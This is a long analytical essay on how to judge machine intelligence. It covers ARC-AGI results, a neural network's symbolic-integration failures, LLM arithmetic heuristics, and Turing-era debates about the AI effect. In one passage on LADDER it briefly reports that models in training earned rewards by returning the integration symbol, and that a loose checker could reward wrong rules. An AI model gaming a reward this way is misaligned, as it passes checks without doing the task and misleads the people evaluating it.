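Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original secret tasks. When the first public contest began in February 2020, TechTalks (2020) quoted Chollet as saying he didn't expect anyone to solve ARC fully within ten years. But he knew that program synthesis, in which software writes a small program for each task, could already solve some of it.

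The winner, who competed as icecuber, used program synthesis to solve about 20% of the 100 secret tasks. The method started with 142 simple, handwritten operations on grids and searched for a chain of them that turned every example grid into its partner. There are about 2.9 million possible chains of three operations and over 400 million chains of four, so the number of combinations soon limits this approach. No entry based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scored above 1%.

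It is hard to say whether icecuber's program showed any intelligence by Chollet's measure. Its 142 operations were built-in knowledge, which counts against it. But it solved tasks its programmer had never seen, putting together a new method for each from about three examples. Searching through millions of chains of operations doesn't lower its score, because the formula measures information, not computation. Chollet mentioned in 2019 that one could add a term for computation, but he left it out.

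A co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the contests, has written that brute-force search shows skill but "is not a demonstration of intelligence". This claim fits Newell and Simon's account, since they count wasted search against a program, but Chollet's formula alone doesn't support it.

### The redesign and later results

ARC looked weaker as a test when researchers combined the 2020 entries. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* gives 31% for the best two methods together. According to Chollet and colleagues, the entries together solved 49 of the 100 secret tasks, all by some kind of brute-force program search. They concluded that many of the tasks were too vulnerable to such methods to reveal much about general intelligence. The contests had also reported about 10,000 scores on the same secret tasks, and each score could leak a little information about the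 tasks. ARC Prize therefore replaced the test with ARC-AGI-2 for its 2025 contest.

The test was meant to measure whether a system could adapt to something new. Solving a task is weak evidence of this if a short chain of stock operations is enough, so it was fair to drop tasks that a program had solved that way. But the redesign also shows that Chollet had overestimated how well secrecy alone would separate flexible systems from well-prepared ones.

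Programmers also used training data to improve their programs' skill on ARC. By 2024, the best score on the original test had risen to 55.5%, helped by test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on the examples in each new task before the network answers. Test-time training is closer to Chollet's idea of acquiring a skill. But researchers had also released 400,000 artificial tasks resembling ARC for networks to practise on, even though Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for.

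More computation also raises scores. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method that used a language model to write candidate programs could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per task. They said that a score means little unless we also know how much computing it took. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar scores differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

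AI systems beat ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. In the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026, the winner scored 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that their system used open-source AI and had no internet access. These are excellent results on unfamiliar puzzles, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test like this may only measure skill at one kind of puzzle.

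The newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses small computer games with no instructions. A system has to work out the goal and reach it in as few moves as people need. The score measures efficiency directly, but only in moves, so a system can do any amount of computing between moves without losing marks.

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions, at a cost of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest in December scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with special software connecting it to the games.

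Results like these raise Lovelace's question again, because engineers can change a model's score without changing the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model scored three times as high when the software running it kept the model's previous reasoning and condensed its records. The engineers certainly deserve some credit for this, but the settings gave the model no information about how to play any particular game. They let it use what it had already worked out, which is more like repairing SAINT's fuses than adding to its rules.

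## Internal process as evidence of how far an ability extends

If a language model's score can triple when engineers change two settings, a single score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in other conditions or on problems outside the test. We can use a system's internal process to predict that performance without accepting Block's claim that the process is part of what makes behaviour intelligent.

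### Two multipliers

Suppose one program multiplies by looking up the answer in a table of all pairs of numbers below 1,000, and another uses the carrying method. A tester tries ten thousand pairs below 1,000, and both programs get every one right. Her results are no reason to prefer either program, but anyone who has read the code knows that only the second will get 1,000 × 2 right.

Choi points out that a single question beyond the stored range would reveal that a program uses a table, so the tester could have found the difference without reading any code. But she would have had to think of trying larger numbers, and if the table had gone up to a million, she might have stopped too soon. If she reads the code, she can see which numbers to test. She can also prove that the carrying method works for numbers of any length, given enough paper, which no list of correct answers could show.

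We can predict what SAINT and Rubi will do from their rules, which people wrote. It is much harder to predict what a program will do if it learned to integrate from examples.

### A network trained on 80 million integrals

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a neural network to integrate without giving it any rules of integration. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and treated integration as translation, with the integrand as a sentence in one language and the integral as the same sentence in another. They needed tens of millions of translated sentences, which they generated in three ways:

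- Forward: generate a random function and ask SymPy, a free computer algebra system, to integrate it. If SymPy fails, discard the function.
- Backward: generate a random function and differentiate it. For example, x·sin x has the derivative sin x + x·cos x, so the derivative becomes the problem and x·sin x the answer.
- By parts: generate two functions, F and G, with derivatives f and g. If the integral of f·G is already in the collection, subtract it from F·G to get the integral of F·g.

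On 500 new backward problems, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds for each problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. One problem that Mathematica missed was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The expression under the root is 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and the integral is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). When Lample and Charton wrote the root in this form, Mathematica solved the integral too. The network solved it from the expanded form, which few people could do.

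These scores count a wrong answer and a failure to answer in time as equally bad. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) points out that the wrong answers should come only from the network. An engineer who needs an integral would much rather have no answer than a wrong one.

In *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, Ernest Davis (2019) called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". All 500 problems were backward ones, made by differentiating a formula and using the result as the integrand. Differentiating usually makes a formula longer, so such problems tend to have long integrands and short integrals. In the backward data, the integrands averaged about 70 symbols and the integrals about 21. Few people need to integrate such expressions, so Mathematica's developers had little reason to prepare for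 them.

Lample and Charton's results show how much the type of problem matters. The table gives the percentage of problems the network solved when it was allowed fifty answers per problem and only one had to be right.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward only | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| All three kinds | 94.3% | 99.7% |

A network trained only on backward problems failed on functions as simple as x⁵·sin x. Lample and Charton explain that it had learned that integrating makes formulas shorter, which is usually true of backward problems and false of forward ones. Someone who tested it only on backward problems would have thought it almost perfect.

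Davis predicted other weaknesses from the way Lample and Charton had trained the network. Its training data had never included a letter used as a constant, so he was almost certain that it couldn't integrate 1/(x² + a²), which any table of integrals contains. The network also always gives an answer. A small change to a backward problem almost certainly produces a function with no elementary integral, and the network will give a wrong answer anyway. SIN, in 1967, could already prove that some functions had no elementary integral. A program can catch the network's mistakes by differentiating its answers, but it needs conventional algebra software to determine whether two complicated formulas are equal.

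He compared the network to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who has learned neither the concepts nor the rules but has seen 80 million examples. This is partly a complaint about understanding, but the claim that the network hasn't learned the rules also implies that it will fail on problems that a student who knew them would solve.

Some earlier evidence, however, suggested that the network was doing more than echoing SymPy, in Block's terms. SymPy had supplied every answer in the forward training set, yet the network trained on that set could integrate some functions that SymPy couldn't, such as x²(tan²x + 1) + 2x·tan x + 1, whose integral is x²·tan x + x.

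### Small changes to the problem

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the version of the network trained on all three kinds of problem. The network correctly integrated 26x⁴² as (26/43)x⁴³, but its first answer for 88x⁴² was 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³. A student who can do the first problem can do the second, because both require adding one to the exponent and dividing by the new exponent.

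Welleck and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 problems of each type, with coefficients up to 100, which were common in the training data. Its first answer was wrong for 45.5% of problems of the form k·x⁴² and 28.2% of those of the form k₁·cos(k₂x), but it made no mistakes on k·x. It had apparently learned to divide by 2, which integrating k·x requires, but not to divide reliably by 43, which k·x⁴² requires.

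The network had even more trouble with sums, which SAINT always split into separate integrals. It correctly integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it gave x²⁰⁵/205. When Welleck and colleagues added pairs of powers that it could integrate separately, it failed on 85% of the sums. That figure may be unfairly high, because exponents this large were rare in its training. It failed on 29% of sums of simple functions with ordinary coefficients. On short problems generated like the training data, it failed on 15% of sums of two functions and 79% of sums of four, although it could integrate each function separately.

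One of its failures was on the constant −33, whose integral is −33x. The network's answer was

x² + x − (x + 16)²,

which simplifies to −31x − 256. Welleck and colleagues found this with a program that searched for failures, so it isn't typical. But it is a strange mistake, and it tells us something about the process that produced it. A system that simply copied the constant and wrote x after it would never produce two squares that cancel. So we can sometimes learn about a mechanism from outside, by looking at the mistakes as well as counting them.

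The mistakes also bear on data leakage, which *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) calls a significant issue in machine learning. Leakage happens when test problems, or close copies of them, are also in the training data, and it can make a network look better than it is. One way to look for close copies is to replace all the coefficients with the same symbol, so that 26x⁴² and 88x⁴² become identical. But if the network had learned a template from 26x⁴² and filled in the coefficient, it would have got 88x⁴² right. Its process was therefore less general than a table of templates in this respect, although it could solve problems that no such table would contain.

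Letting the network give more answers hides some of these faults from anyone who sees only the checked results. When a program checked every answer, the failure rate for exponentials such as k₁·e^(k₂x) fell from about 30% with one answer to about 3% with 500. When the first answer was wrong but a correct one was among the 500, the network gave the wrong answer an average probability of about 92% and often ranked the correct ones near the bottom of the list.

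On the ability-based view, the network and the checker together can integrate most of these exponentials, and it doesn't matter that the checker does some of the work. But knowing how they divide the work helps us predict where the pair will fail. It will do badly on problems where checking is slow or where the network gives the right answer too low a probability to include it among its candidates. For the sums of powers, 71% of problems remained unsolved even with fifty candidate answers per problem.

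### Learning from easier integrals

These failures were found in one network from 2019, and later models may not share them. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach general-purpose language models to integrate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned a reward more likely. This doesn't work if the problems are so hard that the model never earns a reward, so their method has the model write easier variants of each problem, then easier variants of those, and practise on them.

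The first experiment used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 110 problems chosen because it couldn't solve them but a larger model could. Its starting score of 1% is therefore a poor measure of its general ability. The model produced about 5,000 variants of ten of the problems, and after practising on them it solved 82% of the other hundred. When it practised on the ten originals alone, it never got above 3%. Only five of the variants exactly matched a test problem, so it can't have memorised most of the answers, although exact matching would miss a variant that differed only in a coefficient.

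The variants weren't always easier. Simonds and Yoshiyama give an example that starts from (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), which simplifies to 1/(x² + 1) and has the integral arctan x. The first "simpler" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1), which would take most students much longer to integrate.

They then trained a somewhat larger model on 9,000 variants of questions in the MIT Integration Bee's qualifying exams from 2010 to 2024. The model's score on the 20-question 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%, averaged over three runs. Most students who take the exam score between 15% and 30%, and about 73% is usually enough to qualify.

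For each question that the model still got wrong, Simonds and Yoshiyama had it practise on about 800 variants, which raised the score to 90%. They counted a question as solved if the model gave a correct answer at any point during 100 rounds of practice. A student, by contrast, has 20 minutes for the whole exam and nobody to tell her which attempts are right. OpenAI's o1 model scored 80% without a checker, and Simonds and Yoshiyama say that the comparison with o1 isn't strictly fair. All these scores date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best language models can do now.

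The checker shows how a good score can come from the wrong process. It compares an answer with a numerical estimate of the integral over five short intervals and accepts differences of up to 1%. One wrong answer that Welleck and colleagues found, −239x − 14,400 for the integral of −241, would pass this checker because 239 is within 1% of 241. Simonds and Yoshiyama compared the final exam results with the official solutions, so the exam scores are probably sound. During practice, however, a model could earn rewards for a rule that was slightly wrong. Early in the project, models even earned rewards by returning the integration symbol itself, until Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

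### Arithmetic inside a language model

Large language models are much harder to inspect than ELIZA, but researchers have made some progress in explaining how they do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that they use a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover some of the cases. For example, it classifies one neuron (a single unit of the network) under two such rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results that fit the pattern 005.

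Rules like these can together produce a correct answer. Suppose that under one rule, a number in the high forties plus a number in the high twenties is between 70 and 78. Under another, if the last digits are 7 and 8, the sum ends in 5. For 47 + 28, only 75 satisfies both rules, though neither is a method of addition.

If a model adds in this way, we can predict where it will fail. The rule about last digits works for whole numbers of any length, but the rule about size covers only a small range, so the model needs a separate one for each range. It will probably do well on small numbers, which are common in its training data, and worse on long ones. The carrying method works for numbers of any length. A tester who knows only that the model gets two-digit sums right can't tell which method it uses.

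Researchers can test a description of a neuron by switching the neuron off. If the description is right and no other neuron does the same job, the model should get worse at the sums that the rule covers and stay about as good at the rest. This is better evidence than seeing that the neuron is active during those sums, since it might be active without affecting the answer.

An easier approach is to ask the model what rule it used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did this with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style grid puzzles that tests simple concepts. For each puzzle, the model had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words. People then classified the rules, because a model can get the grid right with a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend.

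Suppose the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, and the smallest shape in every example happens to be blue. A model that removes the blue shape will get full marks if the smallest shape in the test grid is blue too. From the model's stated rule, we can see the problem and know to set a new puzzle in which the smallest shape is red.

A model's stated rule is another of its outputs, and it may not describe the process that produced the grid. The stated rules almost always matched the models' grids, even when the grids were wrong, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But a matching rule doesn't show what caused an answer, since a person can solve a puzzle on a hunch and then think of a rule that fits. Switching off part of a network can provide that causal evidence.

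### Messy and clean processes

A system with a single clean method will often succeed on new problems where one with a messy collection of rules fails, but there are many exceptions.

Rubi has thousands of rules and solves far more integrals than several systems with more general methods. With enough rules, a bag of heuristics for addition could also be perfect up to some very large number. A clean method can also have a narrow range. Choi discusses the circuits that computers use to add. An eight-bit adder carries from one digit to the next as a schoolchild does, but it has room for only eight binary digits, so it can't accept the number 256. SIN's procedure for polynomials multiplied by e^(x²) is equally clean, but it is useless for almost everything else.

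People use shortcuts too. Most of us multiply 3 by 4 by remembering the answer, and Choi argues that we have to store results like this because we can't keep track of many steps in our heads. Many calculus students integrate powers by adding one to the exponent and dividing, without remembering why this works. The rule fails for 1/x, where applying it means dividing by zero. A student who forgets this one exception can still integrate powers.

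So discovering that a system uses a shortcut isn't enough to show that it lacks an ability. We also need to know where the shortcut fails and how many of the problems we care about are affected. The student's shortcut fails for one exponent, while the 2019 network's failed for nearly half the coefficients of x⁴².

### When testing is enough

We can sometimes find out how far a system's ability extends without examining its internal process. If a system fails on one problem in a thousand, its chance of getting 3,000 randomly chosen problems right is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if it gets all 3,000 right, it very probably fails on fewer than one problem in a thousand.

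Testing on a random sample works only if the problems we care about come from the same source as the test problems. The network trained on backward problems would have done very well on any random sample of them, but we would have learned nothing from that about whether it could integrate x⁵·sin x. A college that only wanted a program to check its freshman exams could test it on many old exam questions and ignore the code, but someone who planned to use it on integrals from a new branch of physics would have no suitable sample. Testing is also impractical if even very rare failures would be serious, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million test problems.

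When we can't sample the right problems, we can choose tests that differ systematically from the training data. Bonard describes how BERT, an early language model, seemed to match people on a standard test of language understanding but did very badly when researchers slightly changed the wording. It had been relying on keywords that happened to correlate with the right answers. Large problems can also rule out a lookup table, as Shieber argued about long conversations, but they can't rule out every other kind of shortcut.

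Bonard thinks that tests would have to be very fine-grained to detect something like Block's machine, and would have to examine what happens between the question and the answer. He suggests measuring response times or recording activity in the brain or network. For example, the carrying method takes longer for longer numbers, while looking answers up in a table might take about the same time for all of them. Testing a system in this way differs from inspecting it mostly in degree.

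We seldom inspect people's internal processes, and Bonard notes that top marks in a few standard English exams are enough to convince us that someone speaks English well. But examiners choose their questions using a lot of knowledge about how people learn and what mistakes they make. No calculus examiner would think to check whether a student who can integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ can also integrate their sum.

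## Why a program seems less intelligent once it is explained

Learning how a program works can change people's opinion of it without revealing any problem that it can't solve. Winston ends his lecture on SAINT with an example, in the transcript published by MIT OpenCourseWare. A student had told him that computers can't be intelligent, so Winston showed him an integration program solving some problems. The student conceded that maybe computers could be intelligent, since he was learning integration and didn't always find it easy. Winston then spent an hour explaining how the program worked, which he calls a "fatal mistake." Afterward, the student said the program wasn't intelligent after all, because "It does integration the same way I do."

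The program could integrate just as well after that hour as before. The student's reason is also strange, because we might expect someone who finds integration hard to be more impressed by a program that does it his way.

### The AI effect

Turing had described this kind of reaction in a 1948 report, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020). He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not, and Winston's student went from the first view to the second within an hour.

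In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck observes in *Machines Who Think* that people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it, a tendency now known as the AI effect.

Hofstadter later gave an example himself. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, quotes his reaction to Deep Blue: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." She connects the remark with Kasparov's defeat in 1997, but the newspaper article she cites is from February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost the match.

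Tesler and McCorduck describe what happens when a machine succeeds, whereas Turing's 1948 remark is about what happens when someone explains how the machine works. Turing's remark fits the student's case better, because the program's success raised his opinion of it and only the explanation lowered it.

### Experiments

There seems to be no experiment in which people rate a program's intelligence, learn how it works, and then rate it again. The closest experiments use systems that give reasons for particular answers or moves, and they don't show that explanations generally lower ratings.

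Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, had two simulated robots play a competitive board game. One explained its moves and the other only announced them. People rated the two about equally for intelligence and competence, though the one that explained its moves seemed more lively and human-like. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports similar results for an AI assistant that gave a brief rationale. 75.4% of the participants who received the rationale said they had seen it, but it had almost no effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was.

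Explanations can even raise ratings of a system's competence. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports two experiments on systems that answer questions about pictures. The experimenters removed the colour from the pictures they gave some of the systems. People who read the systems' explanations gave the systems higher competence ratings than those who didn't, even for things the systems did badly.

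*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. One robot explained itself with unlabelled numbers that nobody could be expected to understand. The numbers made it seem smarter to people both with and without a background in AI. Some of those with a background associated mathematics with intelligence, while some of those without one were impressed because they couldn't follow the explanation.

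The robot with the numbers fits Turing's remark fairly well, since an uninformative explanation doesn't remove the temptation to imagine intelligence. The other experiments hardly test the remark, because hearing why a robot made one move doesn't let anyone predict the next. Winston's student, by contrast, had learned enough to work through a new integral as the program would.

A better test would show all participants the same solved integrals and then teach half the participants the rules used to solve them. The experimenters could tell some of this group that a program used the rules and the rest that a student did. If ratings of intelligence fell only for the program, that would suggest a prejudice against machines. The experimenters could also ask participants to predict which new integrals the program would solve, to find out whether those who rated it lower had learned anything about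 its abilities.

### Was the student biased?

The student said at the start that computers can't be intelligent, so he may just have been looking for a reason to return to that opinion. Peter Millican, whom Proudfoot discusses, thinks Turing's 1948 remark was a warning about such cases. He reads Turing as saying that our judgements of intelligence depend on our assumptions, and that we should guard against this.

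The student's reasoning makes sense if we add his original opinion as a premise:

1. No computer is intelligent.
2. This computer integrates by a certain method.
3. So integrating by that method doesn't take intelligence.
4. I integrate by the same method.
5. So my integrating doesn't take intelligence either.

Hofstadter's remark about chess seems to rely on a similar premise about Deep Blue. The argument is consistent, but it can't support its first premise, which the student and Winston were arguing about. Someone who starts from the premise that a student needs intelligence to integrate this way can argue that the program does too, because both use the same method. The shared method is a reason to judge the student's and the program's integration alike, but not a reason to judge either unintelligent.

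Prejudice against machines can't be the whole explanation, because we judge people the same way. Winston points out that friends who solve a problem seem very smart until they tell us how they did it. This may be because following a solution is much easier than finding one. Once someone suggests replacing x by 2012 − x in the Integration Bee problem, the rest is easy, but most of us wouldn't have thought of that substitution. Similarly, after an hour's explanation at the blackboard, each of a program's steps looks obvious, including the choice of which step to take next.

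Bias can also work in the program's favour. Turing found that playing chess against a set of written rules gave him "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". If a similar feeling prompted the student's first concession, the explanation may have corrected a bias instead of causing one. So we can't decide which of the student's two opinions to trust just from knowing that people are biased about machines.

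### Had he learned something?

Sometimes an explanation should lower our opinion of a program. Someone who thinks ELIZA is following the conversation, and then learns that it is swapping pronouns, has discovered that the process is much simpler than they had assumed from its replies.

The student may have made a discovery of this kind about integration. Winston tells his class that SAINT needed surprisingly little knowledge for the problems on a calculus final. He also thinks the average depth of its solutions, about three levels, shows how hard the problems are. If the average were ten, he says, we would wonder how anybody could do them, and at five, only future mathematics professors would get them right. He says "us ordinary mortals can do a pretty good job" when the average is three.

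This is a good reason to be less impressed by any program or person that can do freshman integrals. Perhaps that is all the student meant, in which case his remark was modest and fair. Many students feel that they are only following recipes when they integrate, and would save the word "intelligent" for whoever invented the recipes.

He could also have had a better reason that he didn't give. He may have expected the program to have the other abilities of people who can integrate, then learned that it contained only rules for integrals. He could then reasonably think less of the program without thinking less of himself. Someone who holds the ability-based view could agree with him, but on this account it doesn't matter that he and the program integrate in the same way.

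The student's stated reason is harder to accept on the mechanism-based view. If his way of integrating is an intelligent process, then a program that uses the same process meets this view's requirement, at least for integrals. The comparison could count against the program only if his own process was unintelligent or the resemblance was superficial.

### Is intelligence partly in the observer?

We have assumed so far that the student's opinion did not affect whether the program was intelligent. Proudfoot thinks Turing rejected this assumption. His 1948 remark appears under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and in *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013) she takes this to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, as many philosophers think colour is. On a response-dependent theory of colour, something is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light.

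Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, quotes her version for computers, which is roughly that a computer is intelligent if it would appear intelligent to an average judge in Turing's test, played in the actual world with no limit on the topics. The restriction to the actual world excludes Block's string-searching machine, which is too big to exist. An average judge is someone who isn't an expert on machines.

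Proudfoot's best evidence in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* is an experiment that Turing describes immediately after the remark. A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of rules that a third person carries out by hand. The first player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. The person working the paper machine knows its rules and the player doesn't, much like the two observers in Turing's remark. Proudfoot points out that this experiment and Turing's later test both depend on how the judge responds. If Turing had cared only about the machine's behaviour, he could have given it problems to solve.

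This is a good point about the design of the test, but the remark supports Proudfoot's view less clearly. It is about what we "regard" as intelligent, and Wheeler notes that we have to read this as "rightly regard" to get her view from it. "Temptation to imagine" also sounds more like a description of a mistake. Proudfoot replies that a machine can do well in Turing's test only if the judge does imagine intelligence in it.

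Her criterion as it stands doesn't settle whether Winston's program is intelligent, because the program would fail Turing's test and failing doesn't rule out intelligence. But we could limit the game to integrals, as Turing limited his first version to chess. Only the student's first opinion would then count, because by the time he gave his second he was something of an expert on the program. The explanation would have disqualified him as a judge without making the program any less intelligent.

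Learning more about a program doesn't seem to make someone a worse judge of its intelligence. We discount the colour judgements of people wearing tinted glasses because the glasses interfere with their sight. We have no such reason to discount a physicist's judgement, since a tomato looks just as red to someone who knows the physics of light. Keeping experts out of Turing's test makes practical sense because they might recognise a machine by some fault that has nothing to do with intelligence, but this doesn't mean that we should ignore what they know about how the machine works.

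Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but he thinks our responses have a smaller role. He compares intelligence to water. We first pick out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but something is water because of its underlying nature, which turned out to be H₂O. Similarly, our reactions may pick out some examples of intelligence, while the process those examples share determines what else is intelligent. On this view, looking inside a program is a good way to find out whether it is intelligent.

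Wheeler argues that the student's reasoning was backwards. People who solve problems are among our clearest examples of intelligence. If the student had found in the program the process that makes them intelligent, he would have had reason to call the program intelligent too, just as finding H₂O in an unfamiliar bottle is reason to say it contains water.

### Would people stop being intelligent too?

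If understanding how something works showed that it isn't intelligent, Martian scientists who completely understood our brains would have shown that none of us is intelligent, even though we could still think as well as before. Turing expected people to draw this sort of conclusion. In a 1952 radio discussion that Proudfoot quotes, he said that as soon as we can see cause and effect at work in the brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" instead of thinking.

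Someone could avoid this conclusion by claiming that nobody will ever explain the brain. But then we would be intelligent only if neuroscientists never explained it, which is hard to believe.

An explanation should not count against intelligence just because it is an explanation. Biologists can explain digestion in terms of acids and enzymes, and nobody concludes that people don't digest their food. What matters is the process the explanation describes. Swapping pronouns and looking up replies may be unintelligent processes. Anyone who says the same about dividing an integral into easier ones needs to give a reason other than understanding how the process works.

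Proudfoot's reading needs a different reply, because it makes our responses part of what intelligence is. She could say that the average judge wouldn't know the neuroscience. That reply would fail once schools taught the neuroscience, unless she also says that the responses of today's judges set the standard. Wheeler doesn't have this problem, because on his account the underlying process determines whether something is intelligent, regardless of whether anyone understands that process.

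A complete explanation might not change our reactions as much as Turing expected. He was talking about things that we can both explain and predict, but we can often explain how a program works without being able to predict what it will do. Slagle wrote all of SAINT's rules, and it still surprised him. A programmer who knows every line of a chess program can lose to it, and may still call its moves clever.
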